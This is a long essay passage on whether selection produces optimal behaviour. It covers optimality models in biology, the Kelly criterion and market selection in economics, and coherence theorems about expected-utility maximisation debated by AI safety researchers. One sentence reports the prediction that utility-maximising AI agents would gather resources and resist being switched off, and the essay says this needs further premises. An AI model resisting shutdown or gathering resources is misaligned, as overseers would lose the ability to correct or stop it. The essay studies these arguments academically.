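Predictions also depend on choosing the right quantity to maximise. Flux balance analysis maximises growth per unit of food. In *Understanding the Adaptive Growth Strategy of Lactobacillus plantarum by In Silico Optimisation*, Teusink, Wiersma and colleagues (2009) explain that earlier attempts to apply it to *Lactobacillus plantarum* failed because the bacterium makes lactate from glucose even when another chemical route would yield more growth from the same amount of glucose.

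Conditions in both the 2002 and the 2005 experiments made prediction easier. The researchers chose the environment, held it constant and ensured that selection favoured fast growth. They also knew most of the relevant burdens on growth before they made the prediction. Someone studying a wild animal usually has to guess what selection favoured and in what environment.

### When inheritance blocks the optimum

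Even if the biologist correctly identifies the best trait, the organisms may be unable to pass it on. The gene behind sickle-cell disease is the standard example. People inherit one copy of the gene from each parent. Where malaria is common, people with one normal and one sickle copy do best, because the sickle copy partly protects them against malaria. People with two normal copies lack this protection, and people with two sickle copies have sickle-cell disease. Geneticists call people with two different copies *heterozygotes* and people with two identical copies *homozygotes*.

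Suppose that people with two normal copies lose 10% of fitness relative to heterozygotes, and that people with two sickle copies leave no children. Let q be the share of sickle copies in the population and p = 1 − q the share of normal ones. A normal copy finds itself paired with another normal copy with probability p, so its average fitness is 0.9p + q. A sickle copy does well only if its partner is normal, so its average fitness is p. Neither version gains on the other when

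0.9p + q = p, which gives q = 1/11, or about 9%.

The share of children born with one copy of each is then 2pq, or about 17%. About 83% have two normal copies and just under 1% have two sickle copies. However long selection acts strongly on this gene, only a sixth of the population has the best genotype. Even if everyone had it, only half of their children would, because a quarter would inherit two normal copies and another quarter two sickle copies.

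An optimality model that ignored genes would predict that everyone should have the protection without the disease. Biologists routinely ignore genes in this way, often out of necessity, because they rarely know which genes affect the behaviour they study. In 1984 the British biologist Alan Grafen named the practice the *phenotypic gambit*. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, and the gambit is to model these as if the details of their inheritance made no difference. Eriksson, Strimling and Cownden (2017) describe it as assuming that a single gene variant controls the behaviour.

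The gambit often works. *Recombinant inbred systems can advance research in behavioral ecology* accepts that researchers can successfully study the advantages and disadvantages of a behaviour without considering its genetics, but cites cases in which the gambit led to wrong predictions. Even where it fails at first, the gambit might work in the long run. For example, a rare mutation could place a normal and a sickle copy side by side on the same chromosome, and people with two such chromosomes would pass the combination to all their children. But Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, argues that even long-term agreement with the simple model isn't dependable, because the way genes produce traits can greatly change the course of evolution.

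Inheritance can also influence the direction of evolution without preventing it. *Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space* reports that bacteria selected for faster migration evolved in different directions in different environments. The direction could depend on how easily mutations changed each trait as well as how much each change would help.

Eriksson and colleagues identify a different misuse, in which some researchers studying human cooperation define the behaviour by its immediate costs and benefits to fitness. This skips the work of finding out what those costs and benefits are, which was most of what Dekel and Alon did. In the successful cases, biologists start with a particular behaviour and work out how it affects fitness from the animal's life history and ecology.

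### Gould and Lewontin's attack

By the late 1970s, many biologists were explaining traits as adaptations without measuring much. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked this habit in a famous paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They began with St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, whose great dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet, they leave a tapering triangular space, which the paper calls a spandrel. Resting a dome on arches always creates these spaces, but each of the four in St Mark's contains a mosaic of an evangelist that fits so well that a visitor might think the architect put the space there for it.

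They accused evolutionary biologists of making the visitor's mistake. The biologists divided an organism into separate traits and explained each as the best design for some purpose. If a trait seemed badly designed, they explained it as a compromise with other traits, so that the organism as a whole was still the best possible. When one explanation failed, they looked for another of the same kind.

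One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. He placed a stuffed male near two nests while the resident male was away, once before the female had laid eggs and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The first time, the returning male attacked the dummy and was aggressive towards his mate. Later he attacked the dummy less and mostly left her alone. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while another male could still father the chicks. But the male might just have learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash did not test this possibility, which he could have done by showing the dummy to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid.

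Another team repeated the study with eastern bluebirds and found no such behaviour. They suggested that replacement mates might be scarcer in their species, so a male that drove a female away might not find another, and concluded that both results were consistent with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked "what good is a theory that cannot fail in careful study".

Gould and Lewontin also listed other ways a trait could arise. Chance matters even for useful mutations. A new mutation that raises fitness by 1% has only about a 2% chance of becoming established. A trait may also be a by-product of selection on something else. They thought the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*, for example, might be a by-product of its larger head and hind legs. And a species may have several equally good solutions. On windy coasts in the Bahamas, populations of the land snail *Cerion* have all evolved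 thick, white, squat shells, but they grow them through 12 different combinations of developmental pathways. Gould and Lewontin thought that which combination a population uses depends on its history. This is a problem for inferring an organism's internal workings from the demands of its environment.

Gould and Lewontin did not deny that selection was the most important cause of evolution, and they counted malaria resistance in sickle-cell heterozygotes as an adaptation. I think their complaint about testing is the best part of the paper. It weakens Hamilton's argument much less than Barash's, because Hamilton's formula could have failed at any value of n.

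### What the reply concedes

John Maynard Smith, a leading user of optimality models, had reviewed Lewontin's earlier criticisms in 1978 and thought the most damaging was that such models are hard to test. He and Geoffrey Parker replied more fully in *Nature* in 1990. They argued that biologists use optimality models to test their understanding of the constraints on a trait and the selection acting on it, not to demonstrate that natural selection produces optimal solutions. If a prediction fails, the biologists have probably misunderstood something, and they can revise the model and try again.

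For example, the simple formula predicts that a lone fig wasp will have no sons, but about 10% of her offspring are male. Biologists conclude that the formula is incomplete rather than that selection has failed, so they add the number of females one male can fertilise.

This is a reasonable way to study wasps, and Parker and Maynard Smith successfully defended optimality models as a research method. But they gave up the general claim that would let anyone rely on the models without checking them. If biologists assume from the start that a trait is optimal, a good fit is weak evidence that selection usually produces optimal traits. And if they can discover the constraints only by comparing the model with the animal, they cannot use the model to predict much about an animal that nobody has seen. Dekel and Alon could predict the outcome because they had already measured the costs and benefits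 in living cells.

Dawkins makes a similar defence in *Constraints on Perfection*. He treats the belief that traits have functions as a working hypothesis, and points to the discoveries it has inspired. For example, Karl von Frisch refused to believe that flowers were colourful for no reason, and this led him to show by experiment that honeybees see colour, contrary to the prevailing view.

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober wanted to test optimality rather than assume it. In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994), they distinguished three claims about a trait: that selection played some role in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection alone is enough to explain it and the trait is the best of the available alternatives. They defined *adaptationism* as the view that the third claim is true of most traits above the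 molecular level. The sickle-cell gene shows why the distinction matters, because selection was certainly important in its evolution but did not give everyone the best genotype.

Their test requires that the model's predictions fit the data by an ordinary statistical standard and that all individuals fit the model equally well. The second requirement matters because an average can hide differences between individuals. If two mothers share each fig and the average share of sons is 25%, every mother may be producing 25%, or half may be producing none and the other half 50%. Hamilton's model fits the average in both cases, but in the second case no mother produces the 25% it predicts.

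Biologists had often accepted looser agreement between prediction and measurement. Orzack and Sober describe how one pair of authors saw "incredible precision" in measurements of a parasitic wasp's sex ratios, while another author saw a great deal of scatter in the same measurements. Agreement is even easier to find if the prediction is only that females should outnumber males. *Novel Insights Into the Life History, Taxonomy, Host Use, and Biogeography*, a recent paper on a parasitic ant, describes one colony with 86 males among 910 winged offspring and an older observation of a colony where about a third were male. It treats both as consistent with Hamilton's theory. Both are, but his formula would need three mothers to give the third in the older observation and scarcely more than one to give the 9% in the other colony.

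Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets that allowed a proper test. One covered a digger wasp whose females either dig a nest or enter another female's. In New Hampshire, the mix of the two behaviours matched the model, and individual females did not differ significantly in the mix they used. The same model failed for a population in Michigan. The other set covered 12 strains of *Nasonia*, a parasitic wasp. Most of the strains changed their sex ratios in the direction the models predicted, but the ratios did not match the predicted values, and the strains differed from one another. Selection had probably been important in *Nasonia* without making its sex ratios optimal.

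They proposed that biologists carry out 40 or 50 studies of this kind, which they thought might take ten years. If 45 out of 50 traits turned out to be optimal, they would accept adaptationism. That result would justify a fairly confident guess about the next trait, at least if it resembled the ones in the sample. Even then, the digger wasps are a reason for some caution, because the same model of the same behaviour in the same species worked in one state and failed in another.

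## Gamblers and firms: whether competition leaves only rational agents

Selection arguments in economics resemble those in biology, with money in place of offspring. People and firms that make money have more to bet or invest next time, while those that keep losing it eventually drop out. Several economists in the 1950s and 1960s concluded that competition would therefore leave only firms and investors that behaved rationally, whatever their reasons. Others have since worked out when this is true. The simplest case is a gambler who bets repeatedly.

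### The Kelly criterion

J. L. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, wanted to give a practical meaning to a measure of how much information a noisy line carries. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while she can still bet on them at even money. The wire is sometimes wrong, so she has to decide how much to stake on each game.

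Suppose the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q, and she always stakes the same fraction f of her wealth. A win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, her starting wealth V₀ has become

V = V₀ (1 + f)^W (1 − f)^L.

Over many bets the share of wins approaches q, so the logarithm of her wealth grows on average by

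G = q ln(1 + f) + p ln(1 − f)

per bet. G is largest where its slope is zero. That means q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), which gives f = q − p.

If the wire is right 60% of the time, the best stake is 20% of her wealth. G is then 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.020, and in 100 bets her wealth typically grows by a factor of e^2.01, or about 7.5. Here is how other stakes compare for a gambler who starts with $1:

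| Stake | Median wealth after 100 bets | Expected wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.50 | $7.20 |
| 20% | $7.50 | $50 |
| 40% | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 100% | $0 | $83 million |

The gambler who stakes everything on each bet has the highest expected wealth but will almost certainly go broke. She ends up with 2¹⁰⁰ dollars if she wins all 100 bets, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10²², and with nothing otherwise. The gambler who stakes 40% typically loses money, even though every bet is in her favour. Someone who believed that the wire was right 70% of the time would choose that stake.

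Kelly showed that if two gamblers play forever, one who stakes the fraction q − p of their money will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of one who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. If many gamblers follow the same tips and each keeps to a fixed fraction, those who use Kelly's will end up with nearly all the money. Betting and reinvesting is itself the selection mechanism, so we don't need a separate reason to expect these gamblers to be favoured.

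The result doesn't establish how anyone ought to bet. Kelly pointed out that the logarithm appears because repeated bets multiply wealth and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, not because of how the gambler values money. If the game stops after a known number of bets, the best stake depends on how much the gambler would mind being broke compared with how much she would enjoy a fortune. Someone who owes a dangerous lender twice what she has, due by morning, might sensibly stake everything.

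Even when the odds are the same, whether Kelly's stake is best also depends on what happens to the winnings. Kelly described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. This gambler should stake the whole dollar, because with the same 60% tips he would be about $20 ahead after 100 weeks, compared with $4 if he staked 20 cents a week. Pooling has a similar effect. If a million gamblers each stake everything on separate games and then share the proceeds equally, their wealth grows by about 20% a round, but only by about 4% if each of them stakes a fifth.

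### Firms that act as if they maximised profit

Economists were already making a looser argument of this kind about firms. The standard textbook assumption was that firms choose whatever maximises their profit, but managers rarely have the information to do so. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that economists could make predictions without this assumption. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows where the stations are can predict which road will still have traffic later, although no traveller chose that road for its stations.

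He applied the same reasoning to a rise in wages. Even if every employer said he would not change the size of his workforce, firms that already used fewer workers per machine would now have relatively lower costs and would survive more often. The industry's average number of workers per machine would therefore fall. He could predict the direction of this change without assuming that any firm was operating as well as it could.

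Alchian argued that a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, which means being better than its actual competitors, just as somebody wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". A firm may also survive by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players' scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Nobody can infer skill from a firm's surviving for a hundred years without knowing how many firms started out and what risks they took.

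Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that firms behave *as if* they were maximising their returns with full knowledge of costs and demand, much as an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the equations. A firm that behaved this way, even through habit or chance, would prosper and expand, while others would lose resources. *Special Issue Introduction*, a 2017 survey of evolutionary ideas about organisations, calls this the extreme form of the argument and Alchian's version much milder.

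Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his 1964 Yale dissertation. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that he built simple models of an evolving industry and found that the claim depended on several key assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

The selection argument is incomplete without an account of how firms enter, imitate each other and grow. A bakery that happens to charge the most profitable price will grow only if its owner reinvests the profit. If she set the price by habit, the same habit may give a bad price when flour becomes more expensive, and her earlier growth will then have spread the wrong habit. And if no bakery has found the best price, competition can't favour it until a new bakery tries it or an existing one arrives at it by accident while copying a rival.

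*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a mechanism that Richard Nelson and Winter provided in 1982. In it, firms finance their growth from past profits, all can use the same technology, and prices are fixed. One kind of firm is then the most profitable in all circumstances, so it grows fastest and the industry ends up as Friedman predicted.

In a real industry, though, growing firms change the prices that everyone faces. Lawrence Blume and David Easley included this effect in a 2002 model and found that a firm's relative profitability depended on how much capital the other firms had. If the industry reached a steady state, only profit maximisers could survive in it. But the industry might never reach one, and inefficient firms could drive out efficient ones in the meantime.

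Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, modelled an entrepreneur who raises money from investors and decides how much of the firm's uncertain earnings to pay out. They proved that an entrepreneur who maximises expected dividends, giving less weight to later ones, is certain to fail eventually. Above some level of cash, a little more safety is not worth the delay in paying the owners, so the firm pays out any excess. Its reserve therefore never exceeds a fixed limit, and a run of losses will eventually exhaust it.

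For example, suppose a firm gains one unit of cash each year with probability 0.6 and loses one with probability 0.4. If it starts with a reserve of five units and pays out everything above five, it is certain to fail eventually, after 74 years on average. If it pays out nothing, it has an 87% chance of surviving for ever. It could pay modest dividends and still have a good chance of surviving for ever. Dutta and Radner found that many such policies could attract investors and gave the firm some chance of lasting for ever.

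People seem to give weight to survival even without generations of bankruptcies to select for it. In the laboratory study *Survival versus Profit Maximization in a Dynamic Stochastic Experiment*, participants decided how much cash to withdraw at the risk of going bankrupt. They moved decisively towards the most profitable policy when it also gave them a high chance of survival. When profit and survival conflicted sharply, they kept too much cash to maximize profit, and the design ruled out ordinary risk aversion as the reason. This is evidence about how people manage money, but not evidence that competition led them to manage it this way.

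### Traders with accurate beliefs

Financial markets are closer to Kelly's game because traders can reinvest what they win. Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner argued in the 1960s that better forecasters would gain wealth and bring prices closer to their true values. Economists call this kind of claim the *market selection hypothesis*.

To see how this might work, suppose each year is wet with probability 0.6 and dry with probability 0.4, and two traders, Ann and Bob, can buy claims that pay out in wet years or in dry ones. They save the same fraction of their wealth and divide their savings between the claims in proportion to how likely they think each outcome is. Ann correctly puts 60% on a wet year, while Bob puts 50% on each.

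They pay the same prices, so the prices cancel when we compare their wealth. A wet year multiplies Ann's wealth relative to Bob's by 0.6/0.5, and a dry year multiplies it by 0.4/0.5. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

a year. This is the same growth rate as that of Kelly's gambler, because Bob's beliefs amount to even odds. After a century, Ann's wealth has typically grown 7.5-fold relative to Bob's. The rate would be positive for any other mistaken belief, so Ann gains on everyone who divides their savings differently.

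Blume and Easley proved a general version of this in 1992. Among traders with the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth in the next period eventually hold all of it. But Sandroni (2000) points out in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if nobody follows this rule, the traders who end up richest need not be the most accurate. A very cautious trader might know that wet years have a probability of 0.6 but hold 52% of her savings in wet-year claims and 48% in dry-year ones, to make her income steadier. Another trader might wrongly believe the probability is 0.65 and hold 65% of his savings in wet-year claims. Relative to Ann's, the logarithm of the cautious trader's wealth falls by about 0.013 a year and that of the mistaken trader by only about 0.005, so the cautious trader grows poorer relative to him even though her beliefs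 are correct.

Sandroni's own theorem removes this problem by letting traders choose how much to save. If they are equally patient, meaning that they discount future consumption at the same rate, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out those who don't. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that when an economy's total output stays within limits and its markets are *complete*, so that people can trade claims on every possible future event, only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives.

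The reasoning is short. Take one particular sequence of wet and dry years, t years long. The value Ann places today on a little extra consumption at the end of it is

β^t · P_A · u′_A,

where β measures her patience, P_A is the probability she gives the sequence, and u′_A is the benefit she would get from a little more consumption at that point. Bob's value has the same form. They trade until the ratio of their values is the same for every sequence, so

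(β^t P_A u′_A) / (β^t P_B u′_B) = a constant.

If Ann and Bob are equally patient, the β terms cancel. The probability Bob assigns to the sequence that actually happens becomes tiny compared with Ann's, typically about one part in 550 million after 1,000 years. The ratio u′_A/u′_B must shrink by the same factor. Ann's consumption is limited, so u′_A can't approach zero. Therefore u′_B must grow without limit, which happens only as Bob's consumption approaches zero. Neither trader's attitude to risk changes this outcome.

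If the traders aren't equally patient, the β terms no longer cancel. Suppose β is 0.95 for Ann and 0.98 for Bob. His greater patience gives him an advantage of ln(0.98/0.95), or about 0.031 a year, which outweighs Ann's advantage of 0.020 from better forecasts. In the long run, Bob ends up with the wealth even though his beliefs are wrong.

Blume and Easley also considered traders who learn. All else equal, markets favour those who update by Bayes' rule and start out treating the truth as possible, and among these they favour traders with fewer unknown quantities to estimate. One theorem in the 2006 paper gave a condition, accounting for both learning and different levels of patience, under which a trader's share of wealth would fall to zero. Massari (2013) showed that the theorem was incorrect by giving a counterexample in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*.

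### When mistaken traders survive

Most real markets are incomplete, since nobody sells claims on every possible future. Suppose the only way to save is to buy shares in an orchard, and buyers who are too optimistic about its harvests push up the price. A trader with accurate beliefs expects a poor return and has no way to bet against the optimists, so she saves less and spends more. The optimists gradually come to own the orchard. Blume and Easley constructed examples in which rational traders disappear in this way because their best choice is to save too little to survive in the market.

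*Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) showed that *noise traders*, who act on mistaken beliefs about the market, can earn higher expected returns than rational traders. The noise traders' changes of mind make prices unpredictable, which discourages rational traders from betting heavily against them. But high expected returns don't guarantee survival, since a gambler who stakes everything can have them and still go broke.

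*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) considers traders who misjudge how much returns vary. These traders can take excessive risks, consume more than rational investors and still have a probability close to one of eventually holding a high share of the wealth. Kelly's game shows how underestimating risk can help. A gambler who stakes only 5% of her wealth on each bet because she dislikes risk typically multiplies it by 2.4 in 100 bets. One who underestimates the risk and stakes 15% typically multiplies his by 6.6, because 15% is closer to the stake that makes wealth grow fastest.

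The 1991 model assumes that noise traders don't affect prices. Blume and Easley object that the noise traders therefore aren't really trading with the rational investors. If noise traders came to dominate the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and rational investors might then profit from those mistakes. The result is therefore a counterexample to the broad claim that mistaken traders must lose their money, but it doesn't contradict the theorem about complete markets.

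Friedman's argument works much better for accurate beliefs than for maximising expected profits, as economists found once they wrote down how firms and traders gain and lose money. Traders with accurate beliefs take over if markets are complete and everyone is equally patient, whereas Dutta and Radner's maximisers of expected dividends are certain to fail. The argument had sounded equally plausible in both cases, and nobody could have told them apart using only the general observation that competition rewards success.

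Even where the theorem applies, the trader who takes over is only the best one present and may not be very good. Suppose one trader thinks the probability of a wet year is 0.55 and another thinks it is 0.66. While they are equally rich and save at the same rate, their errors nearly cancel, and the price of a wet-year claim implies a probability of 0.605. The first trader is slightly more accurate, so he eventually takes over, and the price then implies 0.55. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes the general point that when the most accurate trader takes over, the market loses any accuracy it gained from balancing opposite biases. A market of rational traders also need not act as if it had a single utility function.

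Selection can also be very slow. If Bob thought the probability of a wet year was 0.59 instead of 0.5, his wealth would typically take about 3,300 years to halve relative to Ann's. If they bet on the weather every day at the same odds, this would take about nine years.

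## Coherence theorems: from avoiding sure losses to maximising expected utility

A trader who accepts bets that lose money whatever happens will grow poorer in almost any market. Her decline is easier to predict than Bob's, because we don't need to know how likely a wet year is or how patient the other traders are. Some AI safety researchers have argued that an agent which never accepts such sure losses must act as if it were maximising expected utility. They call the results behind this claim *coherence theorems*.

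A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, and the *expected utility* of a gamble is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility and assigns 10 to a holiday in Rome, 6 to one in Paris and 0 to staying at home. It will choose Paris over a 50% chance of Rome, which is worth 5, but will give up Paris for a 70% chance of Rome, which is worth 7.

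A *dominated strategy* is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. The premises of the coherence argument are that capable agents will not pursue dominated strategies, and that any agent which avoids them acts as if maximising expected utility. The conclusion is that capable agents will act as if maximising expected utility.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave an early version of the argument in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). He claimed to derive expected utility maximisation from an agent's lack of "vulnerabilities", his term for ways of losing resources for no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later compared the theorems to many spotlights shining on one mathematical structure. People who use the argument usually also predict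 that expected utility maximisers will gather resources and resist being switched off, but these predictions need further premises.

### A money pump and a Dutch book

Carol prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and she will pay a cent to exchange any drink for one she prefers. She starts with tea. A stallholder gives her a cocoa for the tea and a cent, then a coffee for the cocoa and a cent, then the original tea for the coffee and a cent. Carol now has the same drink as before and three cents less, and the stallholder can repeat the cycle, which is called a *money pump*. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to assign tea a higher number than coffee, coffee a higher number than cocoa, and cocoa a higher number than tea.

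Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, stated the general result as a small theorem. Let P(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from x to y, negative if it would want compensation. Suppose no round trip costs the agent money overall. Then if P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both positive, P(z, x) must be negative. Otherwise the trip from x to y to z and back to x would cost the agent money.

A *Dutch book* exploits beliefs in a similar way. Dan thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will stay dry, so he regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells him both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so Dan loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If he put both chances at 40%, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from him for 80 cents and collect $1. Dan can avoid a sure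 loss only if his two probabilities add up to 100%. Similar bets guarantee a loss for people who break the other rules of probability or who plan to update their beliefs by anything other than Bayes' rule.

The same reasoning lets an observer work out an agent's beliefs from the prices it accepts. Wentworth compares this to using the prices of options on a stock to calculate the market-implied probability of each future stock price.

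Carol and Dan lose money only because somebody offers them these trades. If nobody in Carol's town sells cocoa, her preferences cost her nothing, and neither competition nor good sense gives her a reason to change them. The argument's first premise is therefore most plausible for losses that are frequent and large enough to matter, since an agent capable of running a business would presumably notice that it was repeatedly buying back the same tea.

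### What the theorems assume

The best-known result about expected utility is one that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent's preferences among *lotteries*, which give outcomes with known probabilities. The agent acts as if maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness**: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
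- **Transitivity**: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence**: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
- **Continuity**: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers X with a small enough risk of Z to Y, and it prefers Y to Z with a small enough chance of X.

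The theorem doesn't mention losing money. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the results that people had called coherence theorems and argued that none of them supports the second step of the argument. Leonard Savage's theorem derives the agent's probabilities from its choices instead of taking them as given, but it also starts from conditions on preferences and doesn't mention losses. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain only beliefs, so Dan could correct his probabilities and still have Carol's preferences among drinks.

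Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closer. It applies to policies for choosing an action after making an observation. A policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities, all above zero, if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. But the theorem assumes that the agent can already rank the results, and so that its preferences over them are complete and transitive.

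Johan Gustafsson, another philosopher, tried to fill the gap in a 2022 book by finding a money pump for each of the four conditions. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so all three depend on the argument for completeness.

### Options the agent cannot rank

An agent that has to choose between two things will choose one of them, but it may do so without preferring either, so completeness is not trivial. Thornley's examples illustrate two ways this can happen. Someone who has no preference between two pots of ten $1 bills will prefer the first pot if an eleventh bill is added to it. She was *indifferent*, so any small improvement to one option makes her prefer it. Someone else may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley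 calls this a *preferential gap*.

The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to give B the same number as both A and A+, while giving A+ a higher number than A.

These preferences seem to make the agent vulnerable to a money pump. The agent owns A+, and somebody offers it B in exchange. It has no objection, so it may accept. Somebody then offers it A for B, and again it has no objection. If it accepts both offers, it ends up with only the egg when it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

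But nothing in its preferences makes it accept both. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent that has given up A+ then refuses A and keeps the album. This rule doesn't force the agent to act against its preferences here. It would do so only if the agent preferred A to B, but then, since it prefers A+ to A, it would also have preferred A+ to B and would not have made the first exchange. The same reasoning works for longer sequences of offers, provided the agent knows which offers are coming and its strict preferences are transitive. If it doesn't know which offers are coming, Thornley thinks a bad result reflects ignorance rather than defective preferences.

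This example seriously weakens the second step. The rule-following agent does not accept sure losses, yet it can't be represented as maximising expected utility over eggs, dollars and albums. A selection process that removed only agents that accept sure losses would not remove it.

Shah objected to Thornley's conclusion that there are no coherence theorems, arguing that every theorem has conditions and that a summary in English usually leaves some out. He offered his own theorem about round trips as one that derives something substantial from the absence of money pumps. Thornley answered that this theorem rules out cycles without requiring completeness, but completeness is already built into the notation, because P(x, y) gives a price for every possible exchange. They largely agreed on the substance. Shah had earlier made a similar criticism without framing it in terms of completeness, and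 he thought people should argue separately that an AI will have preferences at all.

Gaps in preferences are common among people. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that anyone with such gaps is irrational by the standards of orthodox decision theory and gets no guidance from it. They argue for revising the theory so that it can guide these people too.

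### Markets and committees

Wentworth had arrived at incomplete preferences through a different argument, about financial markets. A market generally has no utility function, because which trades it will accept depends on how wealth is divided among its traders. Yet markets are the standard example of a system that outsiders cannot easily take money from, so by the coherence argument we would expect them to have one.

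Suppose that Ann always spends 80% of her wealth on rice and 20% on beans, Bob does the reverse, and between them they own 100 kilograms of each. If Ann has three quarters of the wealth, they will settle on a price of about 1.86 kilograms of beans for a kilogram of rice. If Bob has three quarters, the price is about 0.54. If an outsider offers them a kilogram of rice for a kilogram of beans, they will accept in the first case, but in the second they would rather give up rice for beans. The pair owns the same goods in both cases, so no utility function over total rice and total beans can describe its choices in both. Yet no series of trades can leave the pair with its original goods minus some rice or beans, since each refuses any trade that would leave him or her worse off.

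In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth generalised this to a committee whose members each have a utility function and can each veto any change. He argued that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. Each member scores every option, and the committee moves from one option to another only if no member's score falls. For example, if one of two members wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms, the committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, but will then refuse to swap one topping for the other. If the number of options is finite, a finite committee is always enough.

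Wentworth called the members *subagents*. They also help to describe an agent whose preferences depend on its past. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. Her preferences look inconsistent until we treat New York after Washington and New York after Philadelphia as different states. She can't move directly from one to the other, so she has no preference between them to act on. Wentworth thought there is usually no reason for competition or evolution to select against such dependence on the past, and suggested that human behaviour might be closer to a committee's than to a single maximiser's.

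In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker replies on behalf of MIRI's researchers that they never claimed every system with prices an outsider can't beat is an optimiser, only that a sufficiently good optimiser will be hard to beat. The latter claim is reasonable, but the coherence argument has to show the converse, that a system which avoids losses is a maximiser.

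### Whether the gaps would close

Nate Soares of MIRI persuaded Wentworth that his committees would not last. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, set out the argument using a pizza that the two of them have to share. Both like cheese least and sausage most, but they disagree about the toppings in between:

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
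| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. They would do better to sign a contract beforehand in which each gives up his veto.

For example, suppose David and John start with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, and get at most one offer. If they have mushroom, they have a 40% chance of being offered anchovy. If they have anchovy, they have an 80% chance of being offered pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they never trade, and their expected utilities are 2.0 for David and 1.5 for John. If both give up their vetoes completely, John's rises to 2.1 but David's stays at 2.0, because they trade anchovy away more often than they get it.

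They can solve this by tossing a coin when they sign, so that David gives up his veto with probability one half. The chance of anchovy then stays at 50%, while the chance of mushroom falls from 50% to 30% and the chance of pepperoni rises from zero to 20%. David's expected utility rises to 2.2 and John's to 1.7. Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either, some randomised contract of this kind will shift probability from the worse option to the better one. If there are no three such options, the agent's preferences already fit a utility function. An agent that can bind its future self therefore has a reason to complete its preferences until it becomes a utility maximiser.

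Wentworth and Lorell presented this as a sketch. It assumes that the subagents agree about which offers are likely, that they reach a bargain, and that they look ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. They noted that this last, odd combination could arise if a designer, evolution or gradient descent shaped the preferences of a shortsighted agent.

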